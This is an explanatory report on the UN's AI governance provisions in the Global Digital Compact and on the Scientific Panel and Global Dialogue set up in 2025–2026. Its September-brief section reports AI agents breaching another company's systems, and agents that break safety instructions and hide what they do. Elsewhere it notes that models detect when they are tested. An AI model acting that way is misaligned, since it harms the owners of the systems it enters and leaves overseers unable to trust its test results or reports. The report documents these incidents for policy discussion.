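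These accounts do not identify which sentences on AI the United States, Russia or the G77 wanted to change, but those delegations won very few changes. The AI governance paragraphs that Surasky listed as reopened are almost identical in Rev.3 and the adopted text, except that the panel was renamed and the dialogue is no longer linked to it. The financing paragraph, which was not on his list, changed more.

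The co-facilitators put Rev.4 under silence procedure until 3 p.m. on 29 August, but this second attempt failed. India, Eritrea, Iran and other G77 members, along with Russia, objected mainly to the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). The AI provisions were therefore probably no longer the main obstacle by late August.

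### Whether stakeholders had a real say

Stakeholders complained about the process all summer. Kleinwächter wrote in DENIC's July report that their consultations were series of two-minute statements with no chance for discussion, and that governments largely ignored them. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), from a research group that studies the internet's naming system, made the same complaint about the two-minute format after the session of 22 August, and added that the negotiations had been closed to the public since July. The co-facilitators had published the earlier drafts, but Rev.3 became public only through a leak, so stakeholders could not tell which passages were in dispute.

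The August session did little to fix this. It was held even though DENIC had reported in July that no further stakeholder consultation was planned. Five days after the session, Rev.4 went out under the silence procedure. The Manushya Foundation (2024), a human rights group, took this as proof that the real decisions were being made "behind closed doors".

UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides from April, counts 15 consultation meetings and deep dives since February 2023, with over 5,000 participants. The co-facilitators had also attended other digital policy forums. They promised to keep stakeholders informed during the negotiations, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch No.4* (2024), and they held sessions for them in April, May, June and August.

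Some stakeholders thought the drafters had listened, at least early on. Speaking for a group of technical organisations, CIRA, which runs Canada's internet domain, welcomed Rev.1 for reducing the number of overlapping forums. In *Global Digital Compact Rev.1*, the Internet Society thanked the co-facilitators for trying to reflect the community's views. The IGF Policy Network on AI praised Rev.3 for its "robust recommendations" on AI governance.

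For the AI provisions, the timing of the consultations matters more than attendance, which shows that people had the opportunity to speak but not whether they had influence. Stakeholders could comment on the zero draft, Rev.1 and Rev.2 while the panel, the dialogue and the fund were all still changing. When they could speak again on 22 August, the AI text was nearly final.

### Adoption

The co-facilitators planned bilateral talks for early September, and another version of the Compact, dated 6 September, soon circulated. World leaders met in New York on 22 September to adopt the Compact with the rest of the Pact for the Future.

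Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact stating that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The amendment did not single out the AI provisions. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted with Russia. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, with the Compact annexed, without a vote.

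## What became of the panel and the dialogue, 2025–2026

### The second negotiation

The Compact left open who would sit on the Scientific Panel, how often it would report and what the Global Dialogue would produce. Co-facilitators from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks that settled these questions. They first consulted governments on 17 January 2025 and did so again on 19 February, according to the calendar on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. Stakeholders had a separate meeting on 18 February and could send written comments until 21 February.

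The first full draft came out on 19 March, after stakeholders had commented without any text to work from. The calendar then lists one information session for stakeholders, on 2 April, and eight readings for governments. Stakeholders had less formal access than in the 2024 negotiations.

The co-facilitators changed their plan for choosing the panel's members twice. In March they proposed two tiers, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy. Guterres would appoint 20 experts to oversee everything the panel published, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute. In May the co-facilitators merged the tiers into one panel of 40, chosen by a committee of 20. Guterres would name ten of the committee's members, and a new Assembly body, the Plenary on AI, would elect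 the other ten from government nominees. The Plenary would also give the panel input on its work, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In June the co-facilitators replaced the committee and the Plenary with the arrangement that was eventually kept. Guterres would run an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

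Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for the G77, later described the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The Plenary on AI looks like an attempt to satisfy the G77, and its removal fits the richer countries' objection, but Oweke doesn't discuss individual drafts. He was also a party to the dispute he describes.

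In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), the civil society group Global Partners Digital called the June draft "a clear regression" because states would now dominate appointments and stakeholders would have a smaller part in the dialogue. It also reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft. They wanted governments to lead and developing countries to get more help in shaping their own AI policies.

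Human rights groups had mixed results. The final text lists human rights among the dialogue's seven topics. Global Partners Digital wanted links to the UN's human rights office and its reviews of states' records, but the text includes none.

The limit to non-military AI became stricter as the talks went on. The second revision (UN, 2025) only referred to the Compact's non-military scope. By the fourth, the limit applied to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. Global Partners Digital had warned that this could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses.

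Governments also disagreed about whether the dialogue should lead to a negotiated text. The May draft provided for the Assembly to adopt a declaration on AI governance. In late June the co-facilitators proposed a separate resolution instead, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. In July they returned to a declaration, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments finally accepted a weaker outcome, in which they would consult among themselves to agree on "common understandings".

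The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the UN record, the United States cast the only vote against another text at the same meeting, so it was willing to object, but it let the AI resolution pass. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, called the resolution a timely and substantive step. Oweke thought governments had settled for a vague text out of political expediency.

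### What the resolution added to the Compact

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or affiliation, and none can be a UN employee. Each year they publish one summary report based on existing research. The report should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can also issue thematic briefs when they see a need.

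The dialogue takes place once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside existing UN meetings. It includes a plenary for governments and stakeholders, a presentation of the panel's report, and thematic discussions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary.

| Feature | 2024 drafts | Adopted Compact | Resolution 79/325 |
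|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | Every six months, later annual | No frequency | Annual, plus optional briefs |
| Early warning | Zero draft only | Absent | Absent |
| Dialogue's frequency | Annual in Rev.2 | No frequency | Annual |
| Link between the two | Panel's work "could" inform the dialogue in Rev.3 | Absent | Panel presents its report at the dialogue |
| AI fund | Up to Rev.2 | Voluntary financing options | Absent |

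Within a year, governments had therefore restored most of what they cut from the two bodies in 2024, along with the sharing of best practices, which Rev.3 had removed from the dialogue's stated purpose. Perhaps the governments that resisted fixed timetables in 2024 only wanted to see the rest of the design first, or perhaps they no longer cared enough to hold up a consensus. Either would explain the return of the timetables without the 2023 consultations being the cause.

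The Assembly gave the two bodies no new budget. It asked Guterres to support them within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

### Forty members and two votes against

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported that Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026. The list had 19 women and 21 men, including two Americans and two Chinese.

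When the Assembly took up the list on 12 February, the United States demanded a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to regulate or stifle AI, according to the UN record of the meeting. The Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

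The charge of regulation is hard to reconcile with the resolution, since the panel can't make rules and is not supposed to prescribe policy. The American objection makes more sense as opposition to the UN having any substantial role in AI. It persuaded few other countries. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. But the objection could still matter, because many of the leading AI companies are American and the panel has no power to make them share information.

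The panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel had four months to produce something for the first dialogue.

### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in its 1 July report that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Over a billion people used conversational AI every week, but a few companies in a few countries controlled its development. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. The panel saw large potential benefits for health, education and science if countries also had the skills, data and institutions to use the technology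 well.

On safety, the panel found that companies largely designed the tests of their own models. Some models could detect when they were being tested, and there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, would follow instructions. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may get clear evidence of a harm only when it is too late to prevent it.

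The panel's members broadly agreed with the findings of its *Preliminary Report*, though not necessarily with every point. Calling the report preliminary was sensible given the time they had. The next annual report is due for the 2027 dialogue, according to the panel's page for the preliminary one.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired it (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). In their September summary, they reported more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gave higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

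Speakers often raised the gap between rich and poor countries, and many wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it. The G77 had asked for much the same at the AI session in 2023. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

Stakeholders had a place in the dialogue, but it is less clear how much influence this gave them. If each of the 1,000 organisations had spoken for three minutes, they would have needed 50 hours. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the process "partly open" and points out that governments don't negotiate the co-chairs' summary, which reduces its political weight. Stakeholders may also benefit from this, because it is harder for a single government to remove an awkward point.

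The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, helped bring together 180 stakeholders in Geneva on 8 July, immediately after the dialogue. They discussed, among other things, how to get human rights priorities into the processes that would follow (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), a post on the coalition's blog, called the dialogue a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation were shrinking.

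### The September brief

Within three months of the report, the panel used its power to issue thematic briefs. According to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, another American AI company, in July 2026. On 21 September, the panel published an unedited version of its assessment of the incident so that world leaders would have it for their annual meetings in New York.

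*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a 2026 press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises the findings. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control of AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that such systems would remain controllable.

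Governments had deleted early warning from the panel's tasks, but the brief comes close to it, and the UN's *FAQ* describes the panel as "an early-warning system". The panel can choose the subject and timing of its briefs, which has given it much of what the zero draft would have provided.

### How independent the panel is

Oweke saw drawbacks in the panel's speed. He compared it with the UN-backed scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity, where governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. Those bodies take years to complete an assessment, but governments have a stake in the results and reviewers have time to find mistakes. The AI panel reports every year without government approval, and its briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its reports. Governments may ignore its findings if they feel shut out.

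Requiring government approval might have changed the preliminary report. For example, the panel wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is close to a policy recommendation. Governments that dislike regulation would probably have opposed that sentence.

Oweke also doubted whether the panel could stay independent of industry, because four of its 40 members held their main jobs at large American technology companies. The resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members to keep disclosing them. It doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it doesn't specify when a conflict should disqualify someone. The governments had also left the panel without rules of procedure, and at the February vote the United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish their own rules.

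Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. This weakens the UN's claim that disclosure helps keep the panel impartial. The article doesn't show that the ties affected any finding, and the brief was not flattering to OpenAI. But such ties can damage a panel whose influence depends on trust, even if its science is sound.

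Governments also wanted to limit the UN's own involvement. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN's digital technology office to serve as the secretariat, so the resolution refers only to support from across the UN system. In practice, Amandeep Singh Gill and that office coordinate the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. Gill's previous office had assisted the co-facilitators of the Compact. The UN says the secretariat doesn't direct the panel's scientific work and nobody at the UN reviews the panel's findings.

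### Money and the 2027 review

Guterres delivered the report on voluntary financing options that the Compact had requested. The UN presented it during the Assembly session that opened in September 2025, according to IISD (2025), a sustainable development think tank. Funding has come more slowly. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel still described the Global Fund on AI as "proposed" by Guterres, and suggested that it might help countries pool resources. At the Geneva dialogue, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress" (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

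The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis (EconoTimes, *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue*, 2026). Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also lead the consultations on "common understandings". *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommends using the panel's work to guide those talks.

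Whatever governments agree will feed into the high-level review of the Compact, scheduled for September 2027. The Assembly can also decide at that review whether the panel and the dialogue continue in their present form, although the panel's members are appointed until 11 February 2029.
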